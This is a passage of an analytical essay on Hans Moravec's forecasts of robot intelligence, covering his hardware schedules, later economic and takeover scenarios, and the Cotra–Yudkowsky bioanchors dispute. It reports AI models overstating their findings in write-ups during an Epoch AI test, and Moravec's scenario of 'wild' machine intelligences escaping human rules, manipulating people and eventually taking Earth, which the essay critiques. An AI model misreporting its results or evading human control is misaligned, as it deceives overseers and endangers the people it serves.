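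Moravec's starting date was also later than the hardware required. The table projects forward from the iBook's 300 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999, at two growth rates, to show when $1,000 would buy enough computing for each robot.

| Generation | MIPS required | Affordable, doubling every year | Affordable, doubling every two years | Moravec's date for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 | 2003 | 2007 | 2010 |
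| Mouse-like | 100,000 | 2007 | 2016 | about 2020 |
| Monkey-like | 5 million | 2013 | 2027 | about 2030 |
| Human-like | 100 million | 2017 | 2036 | 2040 |

The wait between an affordable computer and a finished robot grows from 7 years to 23 if computers double in power every year, but stays at three or four years if they double every two years. The schedule looks as if Moravec had kept the older, slower rate and allowed a few years to turn each computer into a product.

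In 1991 Moravec had used a slower rate, writing that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. He estimated then that his first robot would need 1,000 MIPS and that a human brain was equivalent to 10 million. Going from one to the other takes 13.3 doublings, or about 27 years at that rate. This was close to the three decades he allowed, so the ten-year steps roughly matched the price trend. By 1999 he had measured a faster trend and raised his requirements, but he kept the steps at ten years.

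The 1999 article contains a similar mismatch. Moravec wrote that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak to match a brain, that computing per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s, and that "at the present pace" the gap would take 30 or 40 years to close. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at that pace. Thirty years implies a doubling every 18 months, and 40 years implies one every two years, which were the rates of earlier decades. *Robots Among Us* (Moravec, 1999), a draft of the article, gave the time as "twenty or thirty more years". The estimate rose by a decade between June and December, with no change in the growth rates he cited.

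Grace (2015) noted on the AI Impacts blog that a later version of the article gives 20 or 30 years. That version describes the computers of 2008, so the period ends in 2028 to 2038, almost exactly when 30 or 40 years from 1999 would end. Grace took it to be a longer forecast than Moravec's earlier ones, apparently prompted by his remark that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990. It is longer than his 1998 forecast of cheap hardware in the 2020s, but the remark was already in the 1999 article. It referred to the price of a typical machine, which had stopped falling because buyers were getting more power for the same money.

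The updated article contains some evidence that hardware progress had slowed, though Grace knew of none. In it, Moravec reports that a $1,099 MacBook ran at about 10,000 MIPS. That is 4.9 doublings from the iBook in nine years, or one every 22 months. The slower rate turned out to be more accurate, whether or not he had chosen it on purpose.

### Evolution at ten million times the speed

Moravec estimated the pace a second way, by comparing computers with the evolution of brains. In December 2000 he matched the number of neurons in nervous systems with the number of bits of memory in large computers.

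| Animals | Millions of years ago | Computer memory | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms, a few hundred neurons | 570 | a few hundred bits | 1940 |
| Primitive fish, perhaps 100,000 neurons | 470 | 100,000 bits | 1955 |
| Amphibians, a few million neurons | 370 | millions of bits | 1965 |
| Small mammals, up to several hundred million neurons | 220 | 100 million bits | 1985 |
| Early primates, up to several billion neurons | just under 65 | several billion bits | 1995 |
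| Apes, 20 billion neurons | 30 | tens of billions of bits | 2000 |

The rows span 540 million years of evolution and 60 years of engineering, a ratio of nine million to one, which Moravec rounded to ten million. In 2003 he applied the same reasoning to robots. Nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's came perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had taken about 20 years to get equally far, so the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry should take them about 35 years.

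If robotics advances ten million times as fast as evolution, a decade of robotics corresponds to 100 million years of evolution. Reptiles appeared roughly 310 million years ago, mammals 220 million and primates about 65 million, so the steps between the robot generations would last about 9, 15 and 6 years. They add up to the 30 years in Moravec's schedule, but they are far from equal.

Moravec acknowledged that his alignment of bits with neurons was arbitrary, and noted that shifting it would not affect the slope. It would, however, change when computers reach the human level. If one bit counts as one neuron, a computer with 100 billion bits matches a human brain, and he expected such memories to be standard within five years. In 1998, however, he had given each synapse a byte of memory, which comes to 8,000 bits for each neuron. At that ratio, computers would need another 13 doublings, which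 at two years each moves the date from about 2005 to about 2031.

The comparison also can't explain why robots should advance more slowly than computers, because the growth rate of computing is one of the two rates it compares. The fossil record therefore can't help a forecaster who doesn't know how fast computers will improve. In *Robots*, the slides for an October 2000 talk, Moravec (2000) said that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years, and that the processing power of robot controllers doubled "every year or two". By that measure, 350 million years contain about 23 doublings, which would take robots 23 years at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one. His 35 years is the midpoint of this range.

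Moravec's main assumption, which he stated in 2003, was that "evolutionary time roughly estimates engineering difficulty". He supported this by arguing that nature's experiments had proceeded at a roughly steady rate even as brains grew exponentially, so a steady engineering effort should also be able to produce exponential growth.

His own history of brains gives a reason to doubt this. Enormous dinosaurs with several billion neurons lived alongside the early mammals, and he wrote that this changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. The largest brains therefore grew little for about 150 million years. That is 15 years of engineering on his scale, but nothing suggests that the next improvement was especially hard. Bigger brains may have given those animals too little advantage to outweigh their drawbacks.

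Abstract reasoning raises the opposite problem. Moravec thought it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so engineers working ten million times as fast as evolution should need about four days to reproduce it. But AI researchers had been working on it since the 1950s. Moravec could answer that they had started without the perception and simulation that reasoning depends on in people. He allowed ten years for the step from the monkey-like to the human-like robot, but he didn't derive that figure from the fossil record.

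Moravec had told Hanson that evolution needed at most about 10^18 survival experiments, a very high limit. Engineers working ten million times faster than evolution would cover 550 million years of it in 55 years. To carry out 10^18 experiments in that time, they would have to perform about 1.8 × 10^16 a year. Moravec credited the rapid progress of information technology to hundreds of thousands of workers. With 300,000 workers, each would have to perform about 2,000 experiments every second, day and night.

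Engineers must therefore get by with far fewer experiments than evolution used. Moravec had good reasons to think they could, since they can copy solutions found in animals and choose what to try next, and computers do a growing share of the searching. These advantages make human-level robots more plausible, but he had no way to tell whether they would save enough work for engineers to finish in 30 years rather than 60.

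### Each robot pays for the next

Commercial development gives a better reason for long gaps between generations. Moravec observed that commercial robots had tended to use techniques about a decade after those techniques first worked in experiments, because commercial robots have to be reliable. This lag would put ten years between generations only if engineers couldn't develop one robot until the previous one was on sale. Otherwise, it would delay every generation by ten years and leave the spacing unchanged.

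Moravec's plan came close to requiring this, because he expected sales of each robot to pay for the next. He counted 10,000 driverless factory vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklifts that could use his navigation head. These industrial products would cost about $10,000 each. The next product, a $1,000 vacuum cleaner, had perhaps a hundred million potential buyers. Whenever robots lacked the reach, dexterity or processing power for a job, companies would have a reason to improve them.

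Moravec had few other sources of money. In January 1999 he applied for a three-year grant from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The application, Carnegie Mellon University's *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing*, says that his group had found no significant commercial funding, and calls robotics "a historically unprofitable business". Small companies couldn't afford long projects, and large ones had other interests. In 2003 he described several American companies that had built transport, cleaning and security robots in the 1980s. Their robots often cost more than $50,000 and needed experts to install them. None of the companies sold more than a few dozen per decade, and all slowly failed.

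Customers also wanted robots that ran for six months without a serious mistake. According to the grant application, the Stanford Cart had made a navigation error about every 100 metres, and robots using the two-dimensional maps of the 1980s could travel for kilometres between errors. Moravec's newer program could guide a robot at up to 60 centimetres a second. At that speed, a robot working eight hours a day would cover more than 2,000 kilometres in six months of working days, so it would have to be hundreds of times more reliable than the robots that used two-dimensional maps.

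Moravec hoped to achieve this with three-dimensional maps. A robot using a flat map can confuse two similar corridors or miss an obstacle that sticks out above or below the height of its sensors. A three-dimensional map holds about 1,000 times as much data, but in 1992 he found ways to process it 100 times more efficiently. Given the application's figure of about 50 MIPS for flat maps, three-dimensional ones should need about 500. He planned for 1,000, which high-end desktop computers were just reaching.

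A faster computer makes better maps possible but doesn't shorten the testing much. Some robots on fixed routes had worked for years without a fault, because engineers had repeatedly fixed the most common failure and then waited for the next most common one to appear. If a company tests ten robots and each fails once a month, its engineers see ten failures a month. Once each robot fails only every six months, it takes half a year to see ten. A company can speed this up by running more robots, but it needs customers to pay for them, and customers want reliable robots.

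The monkey-like robot would be delayed further because most of the experience for its simulator would have to come from mouse-like robots in homes and workplaces. Programmers could hardly finish the simulator before those robots were common.

These are sound reasons for robots to arrive later than their computers, though Moravec never estimated how many years any of them would add. They also fit poorly with his 1998 remark to Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He limited that claim to circumstances at the time, and it was reasonable for robots with the computing power of an insect. But in his 1999 schedule, with computers doubling in power every year, computing would soon have stopped being the bottleneck, and something else would have limited progress for most of the following 40 years.

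### The 2003 schedule

In October 2003 Moravec moved the whole sequence back. He now expected the first universal robots perhaps by 2020, and said the other three generations could be available within about 30, 40 and 50 years.

| Generation | 1991 dates | 1999 date | 2003 date | MIPS in 2003 | Increase in MIPS since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 2000–2010 | 2010 | 2020 | 10,000 | 2 times |
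| Mouse-like | 2010–2020 | about 2020 | about 2033 | 300,000 | 3 times |
| Monkey-like | 2020–2030 | about 2030 | about 2043 | 10 million | 2 times |
| Human-like | 2030–2040 | 2040 | about 2053 | 300 million | 3 times |

In the four years between *Rise of the Robots* and his 2003 article, Moravec pushed the first robot's date back by ten years. He had also raised the computing power of the first three robots exactly tenfold since his 1993 paper, and that of the human-like robot a hundredfold. He didn't explain the latest increase. The 2003 article still estimates the human brain's computing power at almost 100 million MIPS, so its human-like robot has three times as much.

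The later dates are approximate, because "within 50 years" is a round number. In *Robotics*, written that July for the Encyclopædia Britannica, Moravec (2003) put the mouse-like robot within a decade of the first one, the monkey-like robot by 2040 and the human-like robot before mid-century. A caption in the October article also puts human-scale robot intelligence before 2050. Depending on the version, the human-level date had slipped by somewhat less than ten years or by as much as 13.

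The higher requirements explain little of the delay. Doubling the required MIPS adds only one or two years, and tripling it adds just over three at most. At least eight years of the first robot's delay therefore remain unexplained.

Moravec's two general methods did not give later dates either. In the same October article, he wrote that hardware might close the gap with the brain in 20 or 30 years (2023 to 2033). The comparison with evolution gave 35 years (2038). The date of around 2050 for a human-like robot comes only from starting the sequence with a lizard-like robot in 2020 and adding three more generations about ten years apart. The delay to the first robot therefore accounts for most of the delay to the last.

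### Product plans and postponements

The delay to the first robot matches the delays in Moravec's product plans. The DARPA grant was meant to produce working prototype software by April 2002, "just as the requisite computing power arrives". In the summary of his October 2000 talk, Moravec expected to sell the navigation head within three years, small home vacuum cleaners around 2005, and universal robots sometime after 2010. But the slides for the same talk put the vacuum cleaner at 2010 and the universal robot at 2020, so the 2020 date had appeared less than a year after *Rise of the Robots*. Moravec's undated revision of *Robots* inserts another stage at 2015, a household robot with arms that can do several tasks and has roughly the skills of a frog.

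By October 2003, Moravec's first planned product was a self-navigating cart from his new company, Seegrid, due in about a year. A customer would push the cart through a building once and name the important stops, and the cart would then drive itself between them. Moravec expected its cameras and processors to become cheap enough for consumer products within ten years. A home vacuum cleaner that could map its surroundings might therefore not arrive until 2013, eight years later than the summary of his talk had suggested. The universal robot, which was supposed to grow out of that market, had slipped by about as much.

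Computing power grew on schedule. Personal computers with 1,000 MIPS were common by 2003, and Moravec believed that was enough for robots to do transport and cleaning jobs in unfamiliar buildings. In 1999 he had written that such robots were "less than a decade away", and he used the same words in 2003. The immediate cause of the new dates was that products were slow to arrive. This delay also counts against his method, which assumed that useful robots would appear soon after computers became powerful enough to control them.

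Until then his date for human-level robots had been fairly stable. *Mind Children* opens with a prediction, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that robots with human intelligence would be common "within fifty years", or by 2038. The 1991 range and the 1999 schedule both ended in 2040. The date had moved only about two years in eleven, much less than the eleven years it would have moved if it had stayed the same distance in the future. The 2003 article undid most of that stability by again putting human-level robots up to fifty years away.

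Moravec's predicted date for the first robot moved both later and earlier. Two months after showing slides that gave 2020, he published an article that gave 2010. The updated *Rise of the Robots* also gives 2010, although it describes the computers of 2008 and he had already changed the date to 2020 in print. In both, the passage with the date repeats the 1999 text almost word for word, so he may have left the old date in place.

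In the updated article, however, Moravec raised his estimates of the computing power required. The lizard-like robot now needed 20,000 MIPS, up from 1,000 in 1991, 5,000 in 1999 and 10,000 in 2003. A robot that could reliably find its way around unfamiliar places now needed 10,000 MIPS instead of 1,000. He still called this the mental power of a guppy, but he raised his figure for the weight of a guppy's brain from 0.01 grams in the 2003 article to 0.1 grams.

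Experience with real robots may have justified the higher figures. But Moravec had said his theory would fail if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once they had enough computing power. Nobody can apply that test to a lizard or a guppy if the required power rises whenever computers reach it. The test remained usable for people, because the updated article kept its estimate for the human brain at 100 million MIPS.

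## What Moravec expected after robots reached the human level

In 2003 Moravec moved his date for human-level robots back by about a decade, but he never expected robots to stay at that level for long. In his 1991 essay, he predicted that the first human-like robots would already reason better than people in the 2030s. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he expected robots to surpass people "in mind and body" in about fifty years. In *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* interview (Platt, 1995), he predicted that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

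| Version | Human-level robots | Robots better than people |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2030–2040 | At reasoning, from the start; able to replace people in every essential task from 2050 |
| 1994 | 2030–2040 | In mind and body, by about 2044 |
| 1995 | about 2040 | No job that people do better, by about 2040 |
| 1999 | 2040 | "Well before 2050" |

Moravec expected robots to take much longer to reach the human level than to surpass it. His forecast puts human-level robots in 2040, 41 years after his 1999 article, and robots that surpass people less than ten years later.

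His hardware figures suggest a similar interval. By his estimates, a human brain has 20 times the computing power of a monkey's. If robots' computers kept doubling in power every two years after 2040, robots would have 20 times as much computing power as people by about 2049. That doesn't guarantee that they would surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass monkeys.

The 1994 paper also gives the human-like robot 30 million MIPS, while the 1993 version gives it 3 million. The higher figure fits the roughly thirtyfold steps between the other generations, so the lower one was probably a misprint. If so, the robot would have started with three times the computing power that Moravec then attributed to a brain.

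Moravec ended the 1999 article by predicting that, by 2050, mass-produced robot scientists would have discovered most of what science knew. This is a bolder claim than his date for robots surpassing people. If robots began serious research in 2040, they would have ten years to discover more than people had in all the centuries before. Robots would have the advantage of not each needing an education. Platt explained that a robot that has mastered a skill can pass it on to other robots as easily as sending a program over a network. The number of trained scientists would then depend mainly on how many robots the factories could build.

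### Companies without people

Moravec worked out the economic consequences most fully in his 1993 paper, which divides the future into a short run (the early 2000s), a medium run (around 2050) and a long run (2100 and beyond).

Moravec expected unemployment to be the short-run problem. As robots took over farming and manufacturing, people could still earn a living by selling services to one another, but only while some of their customers earned wages in those industries. Once the last workers left, the money paid to robot companies would reach only their owners. At the extreme, robots would fill warehouses with goods that people couldn't afford.

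Moravec expected the majority to vote for a different system rather than depend on a few hereditary owners. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. His own plan was to tax the companies and distribute the money through the American social security system, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. In the interview with Blair, he said that workers who had lost their jobs to automation could retire first, in progressively younger age groups.

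Moravec expected that by around 2050 companies would run without human employees and, in the 1999 version of his forecast, without human investors either. People would still control these companies as customers and voters. Robots would have no vote, and Moravec had few qualms about this because engineers could build them to enjoy serving people.

Moravec also wanted to build the law into the companies themselves. A company's mind would work like that of a human-like robot, with conditioning modules determining which outcomes it prefers. If those modules contained all of corporate law, including human rights, a company would have no desire to cheat. He compared this to the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots. He expected companies to find creative interpretations of the law at first, so people would have to adjust the rules. Other built-in clauses would make companies act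 together against any that broke the law, and make those that grew too large split up.

Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and their laws, and called that design work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

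In his 1993 paper, Moravec expected the companies to develop detailed models of human psychology to win customers, and to steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". But those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and write their laws. A company that can persuade people to buy a product could presumably also persuade them to vote for a lower tax, a further difficulty that Moravec didn't pursue.

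### Tame and wild intelligences

High taxes and strict rules on Earth would give companies a reason to move their larger and more dangerous research into space. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local materials and sunlight to grow into a station of almost any size, then send its designs home. If the parent company went bankrupt, the station would keep running unsupervised. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

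In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec contrasted "tame" superintelligences that would look after people with "wild" ones beyond human control, and thought the future belonged to the wild ones.

Moravec thought people could join the robots by having their minds copied into machines. In the procedure he described in 1991, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models how that layer behaves. The patient and the surgeon compare the program's signals with the layer's own until they match almost perfectly. The program then takes over from the layer, and the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the finished program to a new body. The copied mind could then run 10,000 times faster, which would fit a year of thought into about 53 minutes.

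Moravec didn't want such people on Earth because a copied person, unlike a company, wouldn't have laws built in and could grow into something dangerous. In 1993 he proposed that people who stayed on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, their income, their legal status as a human and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space. He thought voters might also let them leave behind one copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

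Moravec called these emigrants and the orphaned company stations "Exes". They would redesign themselves freely, trade inventions and compete, and a neighbour would probably absorb any that fell behind. In the later chapters of *Robot*, robots spread through space in a colonising wave and then disappear into "increasingly pure thinking stuff".

Moravec gave few dates for this beyond the heading "2100 and beyond". In a 1992 speech, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he said space would belong to machines as they became smarter "over the coming decades". He expected the Exes to develop faster than the machines on Earth and eventually to want the planet for themselves. He told Platt that humanity wouldn't last long after that, though he thought the takeover would be quick and painless. He gave his whole projection at least a 50 percent chance of coming true.

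### Why the schedule has no sudden jump

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that if people could create human-level machines, more intelligent beings could follow "shortly thereafter".

Moravec accepted the mechanism behind this idea. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that machines would sooner or later improve themselves without help. In the 1993 paper, an owner could tell a human-like robot to make a smarter robot, and automated research would produce better robot researchers as well as new products. In 2000, he expected engineers to hand over more and more of the search for new designs to increasingly powerful machines. All of this should speed up progress, but his schedule doesn't account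 for it.

Moravec came closest to admitting the problem in the preface to *Robot* (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, 1998). He explained that he got the ten-year steps by matching animals' brains to steadily rising computer power. He noted that evolution's steps had become shorter, from 300 million years to reach the lizard level to 50 million years for the last step, from monkey to human. He wrote that his own schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

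David Villa had raised self-improvement with Moravec a month earlier, in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others. Moravec's reply covered only the cost of such a project and the lack of support for it, which explains why nobody was about to start the process in 1998 but not how fast it would run once started.

The 1993 paper suggests a partial explanation. Moravec expected very rapid growth, but he thought people would confine it to space. He called "freely compounding superintelligence" too dangerous for Earth, where taxes, laws and the tastes of human customers would hold machines back. His forecast assumes people can still enforce their rules on machines that have surpassed them.

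Even without self-improvement, machines would not stay at the human level for long. Bostrom (1998), a philosopher, pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that if processor speed doubles every 18 months, a human-level program will think twice as fast after 18 months, and about 100 times as fast after ten years, with no change to its software. He called such a mind a weak superintelligence because it is much faster than a human mind but otherwise no more able. He also expected a feedback loop in which AI systems helped to build better ones.

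A small model shows how much the feedback matters. Suppose robots reach the human level in 2040 and take two years to double their computing power, close to the rate in Moravec's 1999 schedule. Machines do all the research, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. But the next doubling may also be harder to achieve. If it requires d times as much work as the last one, it takes r = d/2 times as long, and n doublings take

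2 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) years.

The last row of the table assumes instead that one year of every doubling goes to building factories and testing products, which faster thinking can't shorten.

| Work needed for each further doubling | r | Years to 32 times the human level | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times as much as the last | 1.1 | 12 | 32 |
| Twice as much | 1 | 10 | 20 |
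| 1.8 times as much | 0.9 | 8 | 13 |
| The same amount | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| The same amount, plus a fixed year of building and testing | varies | 7 | 12 |

The second row matches Moravec's steady schedule. Growth stays steady if research gets harder exactly as fast as the researchers improve, or if machine researchers add nothing.

A thirty-two-fold increase in computing power takes between 4 and 12 years in all five cases, so Moravec's estimate of about a decade for the first step past the human level holds up under very different assumptions. His later dates depend much more on r. At the steady rate, computing power grows about a billionfold between 2040 and 2100. The same growth is complete by 2059 if r is 0.9 and by 2044 if r is 0.5, but it takes more than 300 years if r is 1.1.

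The model measures computing power, which is not the same as intelligence. If r is less than 1, it also has to break down eventually, because it predicts infinite computing power at a definite date. But it shows that Moravec and the believers in an intelligence explosion would have needed to settle whether each improvement helps the researchers more than it adds to the difficulty of the next one.

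### AI research by AI systems in 2026

By 2026 the leading AI companies were trying to build automated researchers, though as software rather than robots. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems can already do a major part of the work, because they write and check much of the code. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

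Writing code is only part of research. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported on a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could come up with a new idea of their own. The researchers chose a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, then asked models that had never seen it to invent something that improved training as much. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully match it.

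This is good evidence that the models tested couldn't yet replace the people who invented that method. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't replace researchers in general, because the test compares them with a human success good enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method would also fall short of that.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares smaller improvements made by AI systems and by people. An AI system wrote a version of some code for the protein-structure program AlphaFold that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. Experts said the system used a similar strategy to the best human programmers but executed it better. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems have helped with four recent improvements. But people developed one of the contest's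 deeper advances, a new training method called Muon that reduced training time by 21 percent.

Other evidence from 2026 points to partial automation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. FutureSearch (2026) noted that Google DeepMind's published assessment of Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gave about a 30 percent chance that the company would report a model crossing one by late 2027. AI systems also proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, so AI can do superhuman work on parts of a research job while failing to do the whole job.

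None of these studies measures r, because none includes machines that match human researchers at everything. Simple extrapolation from the help AI provides now doesn't work either. If machines do 80 percent of research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes five times as fast, and if machines do 99 percent, it becomes 100 times as fast. The last few tasks to be automated could therefore speed up research more than all the earlier ones, and a modest speed-up in 2026 is compatible with either a slow or a very fast advance past the human level.

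### "I don't consider it a demise"

Moravec thought people should help robots replace them and then "bow out" once they had nothing left to contribute. He argued that people pass on two kinds of inheritance, one through their genes and the other through language, books and machines. The second was already much larger, and intelligent robots would allow it to continue without human bodies. He regarded robots as humanity's children, no more a cause of extinction than any new generation. He also thought robot descendants could survive an asteroid impact or another disaster that would kill everyone on Earth.

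Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay about Moravec's ideas. Other critics said that a machine could never be conscious. If they are right, nobody would be there to enjoy the future that Moravec wanted people to make way for. Moravec answered that nobody could prove a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed to be and said it was. His answer is a reason to treat such a robot carefully, but it only weakly supports letting it replace everyone.

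Moravec's account of the Exes also makes it doubtful that they would remain humanity's children in any sense that matters to people. Their built-in laws would lose force as they redesigned themselves, and natural selection would determine which of their principles survived. He expected them to stay decent anyway, because in a society of immortals a good reputation brings partners and trade. But this reason applies mainly to how Exes treat one another, because people living in retirement on Earth would have little to trade.

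The strongest objection in Platt's interview is about consent. When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't want this kind of progress, Moravec first said they would get used to it and should enjoy the wealth. He then said he only wanted to give people a choice, though moments earlier he had said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is. They could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that talks and seems to care about them, and he thought they would want each one.

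Each purchase may be voluntary, but nobody who buys a robot to clean the house is agreeing to the end of the human species. Those who never buy one would be replaced too. Moravec's comparison with children doesn't show consent either, because parents can have children without agreeing to let them take over the home while the parents still live there.

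## 2020 to 2021: the dispute over forecasts based on the brain's computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, revived the idea of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report estimates when someone will first train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had estimated when a computer powerful enough to run a human-level mind would become cheap, while Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train such a mind, which takes far more computing than running it. She also allowed for growing budgets and better algorithms, and she gave probabilities for a range of dates, with a median of about 2052, whereas Moravec had given a single date.

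In December 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole family of such forecasts, starting with Moravec's.

### Six anchors and a median of 2052

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computing advanced AI will need. Moravec used one, the computing power of a brain, while Cotra used six. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long blog post on the dispute, explains Cotra's six step by step.

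Cotra started with Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, and multiplied it by ten because she guessed that engineers' designs would be less efficient than nature's. A neural network that performs 10^16 operations per second would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Trends in earlier networks suggested that training one this large would take at least 10^30 operations. The total also depends on the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine learns the result in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra used three horizons, each requiring a thousand times as much training as the one before.

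| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Everything one brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Everything all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

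According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The growing-up figure is the closest to Moravec's reasoning. It is 10^15 operations per second multiplied by the roughly 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence. Moravec had also allowed for some training, on factory supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer. If such a machine trained a human-like robot for a year, it would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to Cotra's lowest anchor and far below the other five.

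In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Computing would halve in price about every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. These gains multiply, so while all three trends last the wait is

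log2(gap) / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃) years,

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the halving or doubling times. With values of 2.5, 2.5 and 2 years, a millionfold gap closes in about 15 years. Cheaper hardware alone, the only trend in Moravec's calculation, would take 50.

Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled the result as roughly 15 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

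### Yudkowsky's case

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an invented conversation between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, including Moravec, whose lines Yudkowsky wrote himself. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.) The fictional Moravec, speaking in 1988, predicts that supercomputers will reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. He says a brain does the same amount of computing, so strong AI should arrive around then. He adds that if he has underestimated the brain a thousandfold, the date slips by only ten years. Yudkowsky grants that the hardware forecast was nearly perfect, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. Because strong AI did not arrive with them, he concludes that the mistake was to infer when AI would arrive from when the hardware would.

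Yudkowsky argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but nothing for the other two. The computing that AI requires keeps falling as people learn more, and AI arrives when the available hardware meets that requirement, so a forecaster can't determine the date from the hardware trend alone.

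Yudkowsky also thought that the brain doesn't show where the falling line is. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must recognise a face in about a hundred successive steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A processor can take billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks that take a brain an enormous amount of computing should take a computer very little. He was confident that people who knew what they were doing could build a human-level mind that used fewer operations than a brain, though people who didn't might need far more.

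Yudkowsky's best-known argument is that if matching the brain's consumption of a resource were generally good evidence for when human-level AI will arrive, it would work for electricity too. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He says they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison of computing power sounds better only because people know less about it.

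He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity, the computation needed for training. Her forecast assumed that this requirement would fall steadily, whereas he expected researchers to switch to another method. But he disagreed that Moravec should have taken training into account, because in 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody knew how to improve a neural network by using a million times more computation to train it.

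Yudkowsky also invoked a law that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, which he credits to Charles Platt, the journalist who interviewed Moravec for *Wired*. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Moravec's forecasts fit the law badly, since they put human-level robots about 50 years away in 1988, 41 in 1999 and 50 in 2003.

### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Several readers checked the first premise against *Mind Children*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra on her report, called it uncharitable in the comments on the essay. In the book, Moravec predicted a supercomputer as powerful as a brain in 2010 and a personal computer as powerful in 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of transformative AI somewhere between those years, with wide margins. Other readers pointed out that the book's forty-year heading implies 2028, and its half-century forecast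 of capable robots implies 2038. Gwern, citing Moravec's later work, added that cheap hardware was only a prerequisite, after which the research still had to be done.

Yudkowsky replied to Gwern that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten more years pass without AI. That is a fair answer, but the dates of 2030 and 2038 come from the 1988 book.

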